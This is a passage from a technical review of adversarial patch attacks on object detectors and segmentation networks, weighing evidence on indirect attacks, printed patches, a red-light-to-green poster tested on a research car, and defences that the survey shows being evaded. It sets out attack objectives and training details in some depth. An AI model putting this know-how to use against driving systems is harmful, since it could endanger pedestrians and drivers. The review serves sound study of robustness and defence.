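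Suppose a photo shows three cars. At first the detector doesn't recognise the patch, and the prediction responsible for it adds 6 to the loss. Each car adds 0.5, because the detector confidently finds an object where the false list has none, so the total is 7.5. Training then makes the patch look like a television, and the 6 falls to almost zero. The loss is now about 1.5, a drop of about 80%, but the detector still finds all three cars. Lee and Kolter say that in practice the detector often recognises the patch with high confidence and still detects the other objects.

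With the true list, the loss includes errors in each car's position, size and class, and it rises most when the detector gets all three wrong. But YOLO's training loss also penalises confident boxes in empty places, so false detections raise it too. A higher loss can therefore come from hiding real objects or inventing false ones, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Pixel values that no image can have

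Liu and colleagues tested DPatch on Pascal VOC 2007, a photo dataset with 20 object classes. Their standard patch was 40 by 40 pixels and sat in the top left corner. The untargeted version lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 2.9. For YOLO, which started at 65.7, their table shows a mean of 0.00, but the 20 class scores in it average 3.4, the figure that Lee and Kolter quote. Patches also worked across detectors, and one trained on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.7.

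However, the training never clipped the patch to valid values. If 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, an unclipped pixel might end up at 8 or −5. No printer or screen can show such a pixel, and an ordinary image file can't store it. A convolution multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so a small square of extreme values can probably outweigh the ordinary pixels in any calculation that includes both. DPatch's original scores therefore come from patches that can't exist as pictures, much like the version of Karmon's noise with impossible values.

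Lee and Kolter compared the two objectives on YOLOv3 and COCO, a standard collection of photos with 80 classes. They trained for up to 300,000 rounds and kept the best of five random starts.

| Patch | Pixel values | mAP at threshold 0.001 | mAP at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch | Unlimited | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Lee and Kolter | Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DPatch | Valid | 39.6 | 26.8 |
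| Lee and Kolter | Valid | 13.8 | 7.2 |

Comparing the patches with unlimited and valid pixel values doesn't fully isolate the effect of the limit, because their size and placement also differed. The unlimited patches were always 120 by 120 pixels, in the top left corner. The valid ones were 80 to 120 pixels wide on a 416-pixel image, or about 4% to 8% of its area, and appeared anywhere, with random tilt and brightness. But within each half of the table, the two objectives were tested under the same conditions, and maximising the loss on the true objects did much better in both halves.

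### What the fall in mAP includes

Part of the fall from 55.4 to 13.8 has causes other than the patch hiding objects across the image.

Random placement sometimes puts the patch on top of an object, so even a meaningless square can lower mAP. Lee and Kolter don't give the exact mAP for a random image, but they remark that the valid DPatch is only marginally better as an attack, so the random image's mAP is probably a little above 39.6. If so, up to about 15 points of the fall would happen with almost any patch, and roughly 26 points depend on how they trained theirs.

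False detections on the patch also lower the score, so Saha and colleagues delete them before scoring. Lee and Kolter's patch developed stripes like a zebra's, and at the 0.001 threshold zebras had the lowest score of any class, 1.27. Suppose 100 test images contain ten zebras in total, and the detector finds all ten but also reports a false zebra on the patch in every image, with higher confidence than any real one. Going down the ranking, the fraction of correct boxes never exceeds 10 in 110, so the score for zebras can't exceed about 9, even though the detector missed none.

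The results in DPatch are similar. When the false label was "bike", Faster R-CNN's score for bikes fell to 0.03, and its scores for the other classes fell from much higher values to between about 9 and 41. The evaluation treats each class separately, so false bikes can't lower the score for cats or trains. The patch must therefore also have interfered with the detection of real objects, though it used impossible pixel values.

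Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, ran a better-controlled version of the experiment, also on YOLOv3 and COCO. They trained a patch to lower the detector's confidence in all its boxes, and then compared it with a plain white square of the same size in the same place. Their attack success rate is the average over images of

max( 0, 1 − N_patch / N_white ),

where N counts the boxes the detector reports with each square. If it reports four boxes with the white square and one with the adversarial patch, the success is 75%. An object that the white square already hides doesn't count, and a false box on the adversarial patch lowers the success rate instead of raising it.

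A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, about 6% of the image, had a success rate of 73.5% when placed at random positions. This is better evidence than the mAP scores are that a patch can suppress most detections in an image. It still doesn't measure only indirect effects, because the detector may find an object half covered by the white square but miss it when the adversarial patch is there instead. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the patch off the target.

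The same experiments show how much a universal patch depends on where it is placed during training. A patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues always trained in the centre reached 95% there, but only about 18% once they moved it, even by one pixel. An advertiser whose slot always occupies the same pixels could in principle use this stronger kind of patch, but it would not work on a billboard, which every passing car sees from a different place.

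mAP can exaggerate the danger to a driving system in another way. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a patch may break one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones, or shrink it to the upper body. The evaluation then counts the pedestrian as missed, but a car would probably still brake. They therefore count an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image has no box touching them. In one of their tests, an existing attack hid 52% of people by the usual measure but succeeded on only 36% of images by the stricter one. Their patches lie on the pedestrians, so this result shows the effect of changing the measure, not of moving the patch away from its target.

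### Detectors with two stages

For speed, Faster R-CNN runs one convolutional network over the whole image instead of running a network separately on each candidate region, as the original R-CNN did. A small region proposal network uses the output to score thousands of candidate boxes. A second stage then labels the best-scoring boxes and adjusts their edges. Both stages use features whose receptive fields extend beyond the candidate box.

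In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) attacked these networks by altering parts of the background. For each group of objects in an image, they chose three small areas where the gradient was strongest and let them grow during the search. They kept these areas away from every object by at least a fifth of the largest object's side. The changes were faint, averaging about 4.5 out of 255 for two-stage detectors and 8 for single-stage ones. On 2,000 COCO images, the mAP of five versions of Faster R-CNN fell from 46–70 to 27–42. Random noise of the same strength changed mAP by less than one point.

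They also tested parts of their loss separately. One part raises the score of a wrong class for boxes over real objects, and another encourages false boxes on the background patches.

| Detector | No attack | Wrong class for real objects | False boxes on the patches | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-152) | 70.0 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 49.0 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

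For this Faster R-CNN, attacking the real objects accounts for nearly all the damage. This is good evidence of an indirect effect, because the attacker never touches those objects. For YOLOv3, encouraging false boxes lowered mAP more than attacking the real objects did. Much of YOLOv3's fall may therefore come from extra boxes, though a researcher who saw only the final 33.3 could easily conclude that it had missed a third of the objects.

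In a two-stage detector, false boxes can also make real ones disappear. The first stage passes on only its highest-ranked candidates, so enough false candidates on the attacker's patches may push out those over real objects. YOLO has no such selection stage, and a confident box on the patch doesn't remove a distant one because duplicate removal applies only to boxes that overlap.

This attacker has advantages that an advertiser would lack. Li and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each image, knowing its full content, and choose where to put it. The perturbations also transferred poorly. Those made for the ResNet-152 version of Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's score only from 49.0 to 48.8.

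In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) extended the controlled region to the entire background. Their attacker replaces it with one universal pattern and leaves every pixel of the objects unchanged. On COCO, YOLOv5x scored 68.9 on normal images and 26.1 with the pattern. It scored 59.3 when the background was random noise, so about 10 of the 43 points lost come from removing the natural background and the rest from the pattern itself. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, fell from 58.7 to 48.7 with noise and to 39.6 with a pattern made for it. The pattern therefore lowered its score by about 9 points more than noise did, compared with 33 for YOLOv5x.

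Most of the objects that Lian and colleagues failed to hide were among other objects, such as people inside a bus or items scattered on a table. Such objects have more pixels from other objects next to them and fewer of the attacker's. This suggests that the distance between the attacker's pixels and the target still matters, even when the attacker controls everything else in the picture.

### Printing the patch

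Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam whose video was fed to YOLOv3. The detector missed objects elsewhere in the scene, even moving ones, as long as the patch was steady. Lee and Kolter believe this was the first physical patch to suppress detections without overlapping the objects.

They write in their abstract that the patch can suppress "virtually all" detections from anywhere in the image, but in their webcam test it had less effect on objects farther away. When they moved it to the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and the detector still found objects it was confident enough about. They reported no success rates for this demonstration, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect falls with distance. The observations do fit Luo and colleagues' finding that a pixel's influence declines away from the centre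 of the receptive field.

The first patches from Pavlitskaya and colleagues, trained only with changes of position, also failed to make objects vanish when printed. The researchers then added random changes of colour, brightness, size and angle to the training, and the success rate fell from 73.5% to 56.1%.

Training seems to need both realistic transformations and many rounds. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tried DPatch and a robust variant from a public software library on five objects, including a car and a stop sign. With digitally trained patches, the detectors' average confidence in the real objects was still 0.88 and 0.93. But the test used the library's default settings, with at most 1,000 rounds of training, while Lee and Kolter used up to 300,000, so it's a weak test of their method.

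### A sticker on the camera

An attacker can also interfere with a whole scene from the camera itself. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a transparent sticker for the lens, with eight blurry coloured ovals. For each pixel, the camera records

(1 − α) · scene + α · colour,

where α, the opacity, is at most 0.4 and fades towards the edge of each oval. The program adjusts the ovals' positions, sizes, shapes and colours. Its loss lowers the detector's confidence in stop signs and penalises changes in its confidence about everything else.

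They tested the printed sticker on a webcam filming driving videos on a screen, with YOLOv5 as the detector.

| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |

The optimised ovals hid about 22 percentage points more of the stop signs than random ovals did, but only 2 points more of the other objects. So an attacker can target one class with little effect on the others, without touching any object in the street.

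Light from the stop sign passes through the sticker, so this attack isn't indirect. The controlled region lies over the whole scene, as with the publisher's 1% overlay on a web page. The sign's own pixels may change, and a limited receptive field would offer no protection. The attacker also needs access to the camera, a much stronger requirement than renting a billboard.

### Newer detectors and driving scenes

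In many recent papers on patches and self-driving cars, the patch goes on the object it is meant to hide. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, places one at the centre of each object, and Cao and colleagues put theirs on pedestrians. These are direct attacks, so their success is little evidence of whether a patch on a billboard could hide objects elsewhere in the image.

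*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test by the same first author as *Suppress with a Patch*, where the name is spelled Pavlitskaya. The researchers put patches under traffic lights, where people often hang posters, and trained the patches to make a red light appear green to the detector. They reason that hiding a light would achieve little because a car's stored map may already contain its location. The patches changed the labels given by both YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 on four street-image datasets, though YOLOv8 was slightly more resistant.

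They then tried it on a self-driving research car. The car's software combines YOLOv8 detections from several cameras with a map and earlier frames. At medium distances, an 80-centimetre poster made the car mistake a red light for green and keep its speed. Within 7 metres, the software sometimes identified the right colour, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres, it always identified the right colour, but by then the car could only stop past the line.

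Even so, the attack was unreliable. Under a clear sky, the patch barely lowered the detector's confidence and never changed the colour the detector reported. Under cloud, it worked some of the time. Where several lights applied to the same lane, attacking one had no effect because the software relied on the others.

This shows that pixels next to an object can still change how a modern convolutional detector in a real car classifies it. But the poster hung directly below the light and, in training, was two to three times as wide, so the attack's range is about as short as that of the BBC strip. The poster also changes a label, which is easier to explain as a local effect than making objects vanish across a whole street. The evidence for the long-range attack still comes mainly from YOLOv3.

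*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) presents the scenario closest to Lee and Kolter's original worry, a sign on the pavement that hides pedestrians. A car approaches a crossing at 30 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian walks across, and the attacker controls the advertisement panel of a bus shelter. Ten metres from the crossing, the patch takes up about 5% to 7% of the width of the camera's view, and it suppresses detection of the pedestrian as the car approaches. The systems under attack are vision-language models, which take in images and text together, so the result doesn't directly apply to YOLO and related detectors.

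## Hiding one kind of object: the role of context

A patch that suppresses every object in view gives few clues about why the detector fails. In *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* (2019, later retitled *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues tried a narrower attack. They put a patch in the corner of a photo and tried to make the detector miss one category, such as cars, everywhere else in the picture. They argue that the attack works because the detector relies on a car's surroundings to recognise it, so someone who controls part of the surroundings can interfere. They tested this explanation by changing the detector so that it relied less on context.

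### Attacking the category score

The detector was YOLOv2, which Redmon and Farhadi introduced in *YOLO9000* (2016). It divides an image 416 pixels wide into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, as *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels, less than 6% of the image, and always began five pixels from the top and left edges, so it touched 16 of the 169 cells.

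YOLOv2 scores a box for each category by multiplying the box's objectness (the confidence that it contains an object of any kind) by the probability of that category. An attacker can therefore hide a car by lowering either the objectness or the probability of "car".

Saha and colleagues attacked the category probability. They wanted the detector to miss objects rather than report false ones, because a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian is more dangerous than one that detects pedestrians who aren't there. An attack on objectness could also create boxes in empty places. Changing a category probability has little effect there, because low objectness keeps empty cells out of the output.

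To hide category c, the attacker looks for

z* = argmax over z of Σ −log P(c | object), summed over the cells that contain a real object of category c.

The search works like PGD and starts from a black square. For a single known image, it runs for at most 250 steps. For the universal version, the attacker trains one patch per category on half of the images and tests it on the other half.

"Hiding" a car in this way doesn't always remove its box. Suppose the objectness is 0.8 and the patch changes the top class from "car" to "dining table", each with a probability of 0.9. The detector then reports a dining table in the road, as happened in one of the paper's examples. A vehicle that brakes for any obstacle might still stop.

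Objectness was also vulnerable. In a separate test, patches that lowered it reduced mAP from 76.04 to 58.49, although the search ran for 2,000 steps per image. The main advantage of using the category score is that the attacker can choose which kind of object disappears.

The evaluation removes most of the ambiguity in earlier mAP results. For each category, Saha and colleagues kept only the images in which the patch touched no object of that category. For cats, this left 160 of 332 images. They also deleted false detections on the patch, so a lower score should mean that the detector missed real objects or gave them less confidence than it gave some false detections elsewhere in the images.

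### How much the patch hides

On Pascal VOC, patches made for individual images lowered mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. A white square in the same place left it at 76.33, and random noise at 76.20, so merely covering the corner has no effect. The universal patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24 on images the attacker had not used. (The starting values differ because the test images do.)

The universal patches did as well as those made for a single image, which is odd because an attacker who knows the image should have the advantage. The likely reason is that the search for a universal patch ran much longer. The universal patch for aeroplanes had 68,000 steps (68 training images, 10 steps per image and 100 passes through the set), compared with 250 for each individual patch. An attacker who knows the image could therefore probably do much better than the per-image result.

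The universal patch's effect also varied widely between categories. It lowered the score for aeroplanes from 79.25 to 29.66 and for trains from 87.59 to 42.07, but for dining tables only from 77.39 to 77.12. It's not obvious why, since all three usually appear in typical surroundings.

Size matters a great deal:

| Patch width | Share of image | mAP, patch per image | mAP, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
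| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 pixels | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
| 75 pixels | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 pixels | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

An attacker with a quarter of the area thus achieves almost nothing with a universal patch.

Saha and colleagues also trained universal patches on street scenes from KITTI, a dataset of images recorded from a moving car. Average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The patch was in the top left corner, which rarely contains cars or people in these images, so it was usually some distance from its targets.

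This does not yet show that an attack with a billboard would work, because the researchers pasted the patch in digitally, at the same pixels every time. The patch might lose most of its effect as soon as it moves, like the fixed-position patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained.

Even an ordinary object can occasionally change what a detector reports far away in the image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photos and pasted them into others, and cups and books elsewhere in the room disappeared from the output or changed label. They also moved pasted objects across 29 images and compared the detector's boxes before and after. When the pasted object covered none of the original boxes, the average overlap between old and new boxes still fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of cases. An attacker who searches for such effects can cause them far more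 often.

### Later versions of YOLO

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, hid stop signs from YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with a patch placed outside the sign. Their loss lowers the detector's confidence in the sign. It also pushes the network's internal features towards those it computes when a grey rectangle covers the sign, so that the later layers receive roughly what they would if there were no sign.

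They trained on 600 COCO images with stop signs and tested on 500 others. With their best patches, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 66.6% of the test images and YOLOv5 in 58.6%. With Lee and Kolter's method, the rates were 24.0% and 6.7%, so an attack that does badly on a newer detector may just need a better loss function. The comparison doesn't include the miss rate without a patch, and detectors miss some signs even then.

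In a driving simulator, YOLOv3 always detected the sign without a patch. With a patch below the sign, it missed the sign for 59% of a nine-second approach. A printed patch also worked with a real sign, but it was less reliable from far away and failed from about 50 degrees to the side.

But Lin and colleagues place this patch relative to the sign's box in every image, so it is always near the sign, like the poster under the traffic light. The attack is indirect and works on a newer detector than YOLOv2, but it doesn't show that a patch in a fixed corner would work on that detector. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compares how patches transfer between many detectors, but the patches it describes cover part of the object.

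### Testing the explanation by limiting context

If the attack works through context, a detector that uses less context should be harder to attack. Saha and colleagues built several such detectors, along with others that use more conventional defences, and attacked them with universal patches.

| Detector | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
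| Late filters shrunk to 1×1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Trained on out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Gradient penalty inside the network | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Gradient penalty on the pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |

The cleanest test uses 1×1 filters, which combine only the features at a single position. Saha and colleagues shrank every filter after layer 16 of YOLOv2 to this size. Six layers there have 3×3 filters, each adding 64 pixels to the receptive field. By the usual calculation, shrinking them reduces the field from 566 pixels, which is wider than the image, to 182.

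This prevents the patch from affecting most of the image. The patch ends at pixel 105, and a field 182 pixels wide extends 91 pixels from its centre. So the patch can affect only cells centred in the top left 196 by 196 pixels, which are about 36 of the 169. It has no effect on the others, whatever the attacker does, and certified defences build on limits like this. In the experiment, no category lost more than 1.3 points.

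The 17 points of lost accuracy can't all be attributed to the loss of context. A 1×1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3×3 filter, so the network is also smaller, and the shrunken receptive field is too small to cover a large object. The modified detector lost about 34 points on sofas and 33 on trains, but only 5 or 6 on cars and bottles. Much of the loss probably comes from no longer covering the object itself, though object size can't explain all of it, since the detector also lost 26 points on birds.

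Saha and colleagues therefore wanted a limit that adapts to each object. During training, they penalise the detector if its confidence in an object depends on features outside the object's box. For an object detected in box B with confidence y, they compute

β(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σ over k of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j),

where A_k(i, j) is the value of feature k at position (i, j) in layer 16, and Z scales the β values so that they sum to 1 over the image. They then add this term to the ordinary training loss:

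L = −Σ β(i, j), summed over the positions inside B.

If 60% of the total influence comes from inside the box, the term is −0.6. If training raises that share to 90%, the term falls to −0.9, and the share from outside drops from 40% to 10%. The field stays large for a sofa but becomes small for a bottle.

This lowers accuracy by less than one point and nearly halves the damage from the universal patches. It helps less against patches made for each image, which cause a fall of 14.5 points instead of 20.6.

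Several things may explain why so much of the effect remains. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a patch changes pixels a lot. The formula adds positive and negative derivatives, so strong influences from outside the box can cancel out. Each position in layer 16 already depends on an area 166 pixels wide, so a pixel outside the box can still affect features inside it. Saha and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient at the pixels themselves, which sounds more direct, but the resulting detector was much less accurate both with and without the patch.

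Out-of-context training images were made by cutting an object out of one photo, pasting it at the same position in another and blurring its edges. A cow might appear in a living room, so the surroundings become a poor guide to what the object is. Training on these images limits the fall to 5.3 points but lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 points.

Adversarial training, the conventional defence, means generating attacks during training and teaching the network to resist them. Here it made the detector less accurate and left the patch about as damaging as before. The version with 2,000-step attacks took almost six days to train. Each patch takes a lot of computation, so the poor results may reflect the available computing power more than the method.

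The results fit the explanation well. The defences that limit context reduce the damage, by varying amounts, and adversarial training does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues have more direct evidence from a single image, in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. When they blanked out everything except the cat's pixels, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random values then changed the label to "dog", so pixels outside the box could change the label on their own.

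It is unclear how much a detector gains from context. Redmon and colleagues credit context for YOLO's low rate of background errors. Yet the gradient penalty barely lowers accuracy, so either the detector doesn't need most of the context it uses, at least on Pascal VOC, or the penalty removes less of it than intended. Attacks still do some damage to detectors trained with the penalty, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly true.

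### Finding the patch, or blurring it

Adversarial patches look like coloured noise, but they can be trained to evade a classifier built to detect them. Saha and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell images with a patch from images without one, and it recognised 98.27% of the attacked images. They then trained new patches with an extra loss term that rewards fooling this classifier, and its accuracy on attacked images fell to 5.54%. The new patches were almost as effective against the object detector, whose mAP was 57.66 with them and 56.24 with the original patches.

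A slight blur over the whole image also raised mAP under attack, from 56.24 to 71.53, most of the way back to normal. But when the researchers applied the blur at random steps while training the patch, mAP fell to 53.25, slightly lower than with no blur.

One could retrain the classifier on the new patches. Saha and colleagues suggest training the attack and the classifier against each other, but they didn't try it. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it gives little evidence that it is robust.

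### Detectors that examine one region at a time

Saha and colleagues write that older detectors such as R-CNN "do not use context" because they run the network separately for each object. If so, a patch in the corner shouldn't affect these detectors. Saha and colleagues argue this from the design and did not attack R-CNN. They count Faster R-CNN among the detectors that process the image once, and Li, Bian and colleagues had already shown with their background attack that it is vulnerable.

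The argument is nearly right, but R-CNN does use a little context. It stretches each candidate region to 227 by 227 pixels, including a 16-pixel margin from outside the box (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*). The box itself fills 195 by 195 pixels, so about a quarter of the network's input comes from outside it. In pilot experiments, this version beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP. An attacker whose patch is right beside an object can therefore get some pixels into the network's input, but for a box 195 pixels wide, the margin extends only 16 pixels.

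A patch might also act through the steps outside the network. It might change which candidate regions R-CNN proposes, and the removal of duplicates lets boxes affect each other. Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and a patch 50 pixels wide and 100 tall lies right beside it. A candidate covering both overlaps the car's box by 100/150, or 0.67. If the patch gives this candidate the higher score for "car", R-CNN discards the better box. If the patch were 200 pixels away, a box covering both would overlap the car's by only 100/350, or 0.29, which may be too little to remove it.

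Even when this works, a box labelled "car" remains over the car, though it is less precisely placed. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that removing one box can save another that the first would have removed, and that a chain of these effects could reach further. A patch would need a series of overlapping boxes to carry the effect across the picture.

So R-CNN is probably safe from the corner patch for most objects, but it would take an experiment to show that it is immune. It is also very slow. Girshick and colleagues report 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while the first YOLO processed 45 images per second, though on different hardware.

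### Using context to catch an attacker

Context can also help the defender. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a detector classifies it as a speed limit sign, the zebra crossing and the street name are still there, and a speed limit sign looks out of place among them.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, used this to detect attacks on Faster R-CNN. Their system treats each candidate region as a node in a network and passes information between all the nodes to build a "context profile" for each region. The profile combines the region's own features with numbers describing how the other regions and the whole scene influenced it. For each category, they train a separate auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. An auto-encoder trained on the profiles of real speed limit signs should reconstruct the profile of a disguised stop sign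 badly, so the system flags large reconstruction errors as possible attacks.

The check for attacked regions is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked region produces a larger error than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. On Pascal VOC the check scored 0.938 for objects with a wrong label, 0.981 for hidden objects and 0.869 for invented ones. Without the numbers describing the influence of other regions, the score fell to 0.866 for wrong labels but only to 0.976 for hidden objects. The check for hidden objects therefore seems to depend mostly on the region's own features, although in Faster R-CNN these already contain some context.

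This attacker is the reverse of the one Saha and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues keep the perturbation inside the object's box, so the unaltered surroundings provide evidence that the object was changed. A patch in the corner changes the surroundings instead of the object. Li and colleagues didn't test that case, but one of their failures is relevant. When an attack changed the label of a horse, their check also raised an alarm about an unaltered person in the picture. They say this is rare. In a composite input, it would mean that one party's content had made another's look suspicious.

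A check that uses only the detector's output has more trouble with hidden objects. In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) turn the list of detected objects into a sentence, with one word for each object's category and rough position. A language model then predicts each word from the others, and an unlikely word suggests an attack. This works with any detector. For YOLO on COCO, its AUC was 0.86 for wrong labels but only 0.55 for hidden objects, hardly better than guessing. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, and a street scene with one car missing still looks normal. The check is more likely to catch a corner patch that makes the detector label the car as a dining table.

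*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, then broke the check from *Connecting the Dots*. The attacker first changes the image until the detector makes the wanted mistake, then works out which context profiles would satisfy the auto-encoders, and changes the image again until it produces both those profiles and the mistake. On Pascal VOC, ordinary attacks that mislabelled an object escaped the check 19.9% of the time, while these attacks escaped it 90.5% of the time. For attacks that hid an object, the rate rose from 30.1% to 87.2%. The changes were faint but covered the whole image. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television, and part of the car park as a table to fit with it.

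Yin and colleagues also tested attacks that could alter only the area inside the object's box. The success rate fell from 88.6% to 66.7% for attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong label, but only from 98.6% to 88.6% for attacks meant to hide the object. They reason that a missing object rarely makes a scene look wrong, so the attacker has less need to alter anything outside the box.

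## Image segmentation: how far the effect travels

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image. For a street scene, it outputs a map the same size as the photo, in which each pixel is labeled road, car, person, sky and so on. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) adapted image classifiers to produce such maps. Most models in this section extend its design, the FCN.

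A segmentation model always has one output per pixel, so a researcher can measure how far an attack reaches by leaving a gap of known width between the controlled region and the target region, then counting the target pixels that change label. An attack's reach is hard to measure on a detector, because false boxes, misplaced boxes and the removal of duplicates can each lower mAP.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, did this for five networks that differ in how they use context.

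### Changing some labels and keeping the rest

Their main test images come from Cityscapes, a collection of photos taken from a car in 50 cities. They scaled the images to 1,024 by 512 pixels and divided the dataset's 19 classes into eight dynamic ones, such as cars, people and bicycles, and eleven static ones, such as road, buildings and sky. The attacker can change only static pixels, and wants each dynamic pixel to get the label of the nearest static region, so that a car on the road is labeled as road.

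The attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

Σ over j in F of J( t_j, f(x + Mδ)_j ) + Σ over j outside F of J( p_j, f(x + Mδ)_j ),

where t_j is the label the attacker wants at pixel j, p_j is the label the network gives without an attack, and J is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. M and F share no pixels, so the attack is indirect. The attacker doesn't need to know the true labels, since p_j is the network's own output.

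If the network gives a car pixel a 1% probability of being road, that pixel adds 4.6 to the first sum. It adds only 0.1 once the probability reaches 90%. The second sum stops the search from turning the whole picture into road. A building pixel adds 0.05 to the second sum while the network is 95% sure that it is building, but 0.7 if the attack lowers this to 50%. In the experiments, pixels outside the target region usually kept their labels at least 98% of the time. The result is a plausible map of a street with some of the traffic missing, and a check that examines only the output would probably accept it.

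The search uses PGD for at most 100 steps and stops once 90% of the target pixels have the label the attacker wants. This caps the success rate at 90%, which may hide differences between the most vulnerable networks.

### Four ways of gathering context

The plain FCN uses only ordinary convolutions. Nakka and Salzmann label it "No context" in their conference slides, which is a slight exaggeration because each output still depends on a neighbourhood of pixels.

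A dilated residual network (DRN) spreads out the windows of some of its convolutions. With a dilation of 2, a window of width 3 covers positions 48, 50 and 52 instead of 49, 50 and 51, with no extra weights. Dilations of 1, 2 and 4 widen the receptive field of three such layers from 7 positions to 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 15.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, found that an FCN labelled a boat on a river as a car, because the boat looked like a car and the network made too little use of the water around it. Their network, PSPNet, uses pooling to add this context. It divides its feature map into grids of 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 bins, averages the features in each bin, and gives every position these averages along with its own features. The 1×1 grid has a single bin, so every position receives an average over the whole image.

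A small example shows how this average carries a change to every output. Suppose a row has eight positions. At each position i, the network has computed u_i, the local evidence for "car" over "road", and v_i, the evidence that the scene is an empty road. It labels a position "car" if the margin, u_i minus the average of v over the row, is positive. Position 8 contains a car, with u_8 = 2, and every v is 0, so the margin there is 2 and the network labels it correctly. An attacker who controls position 1 raises v_1 to 24. The average becomes 24/8 = 3, the margin at position 8 becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the network labels the car "road". The margin at position 2, right beside the attacker's position, also falls by 3.

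An attacker's effect on a global average depends on the area they control, regardless of distance. PSPNet's feature map is an eighth of the image's width and height, so a Cityscapes image at this size gives a map of 128 by 64, or 8,192, positions. To move the average by 3, an attacker who controls half of the map has to raise v by 6 at each position they control. An attacker who controls 2.3% of it has to raise v by about 130, which may be more than the network's features can reach.

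Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *PSANet*, added an attention module to an FCN. It connects each position to all the others through learned weights, and Zhao and colleagues use it both to collect information from other positions and to distribute information to them. DANet, from Fu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Attention Network for Scene Segmentation*, computes the new feature at position j as

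E_j = A_j + α Σ over i of s_ji · D_i,

where A_j is the local feature, D_i is the information from position i, and α is a learned factor. The weights s_ji sum to 1 over i, and are larger the more similar the features at i and j are, however far apart the positions lie.

This can weaken the protection a small area gives. If position 1 in the example had a weight of 0.5 at position 8, instead of 1/8, raising v_1 to 6 would shift the margin there by 3. An attacker may be able to get such a weight by making the features at position 1 resemble those of the car. Fu and colleagues expected selective weights to protect small, inconspicuous objects from prominent ones. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary photos, where nobody has designed the prominent object to resemble the small one.

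These modules improve accuracy, which is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). This score applies the overlap measure for boxes to the pixels of each class, then averages over classes. On Cityscapes, Fu and colleagues raised mIoU from 70.0% to 75.7% by adding attention between positions to a dilated FCN. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, Zhao and colleagues raised it from 37.2% to 40.1% with the global average alone and to 41.7% with all four grids. More than half of that gain therefore came from the global average, the only component that ties every output to every part of the image.

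### Success at 50, 100 and 150 pixels

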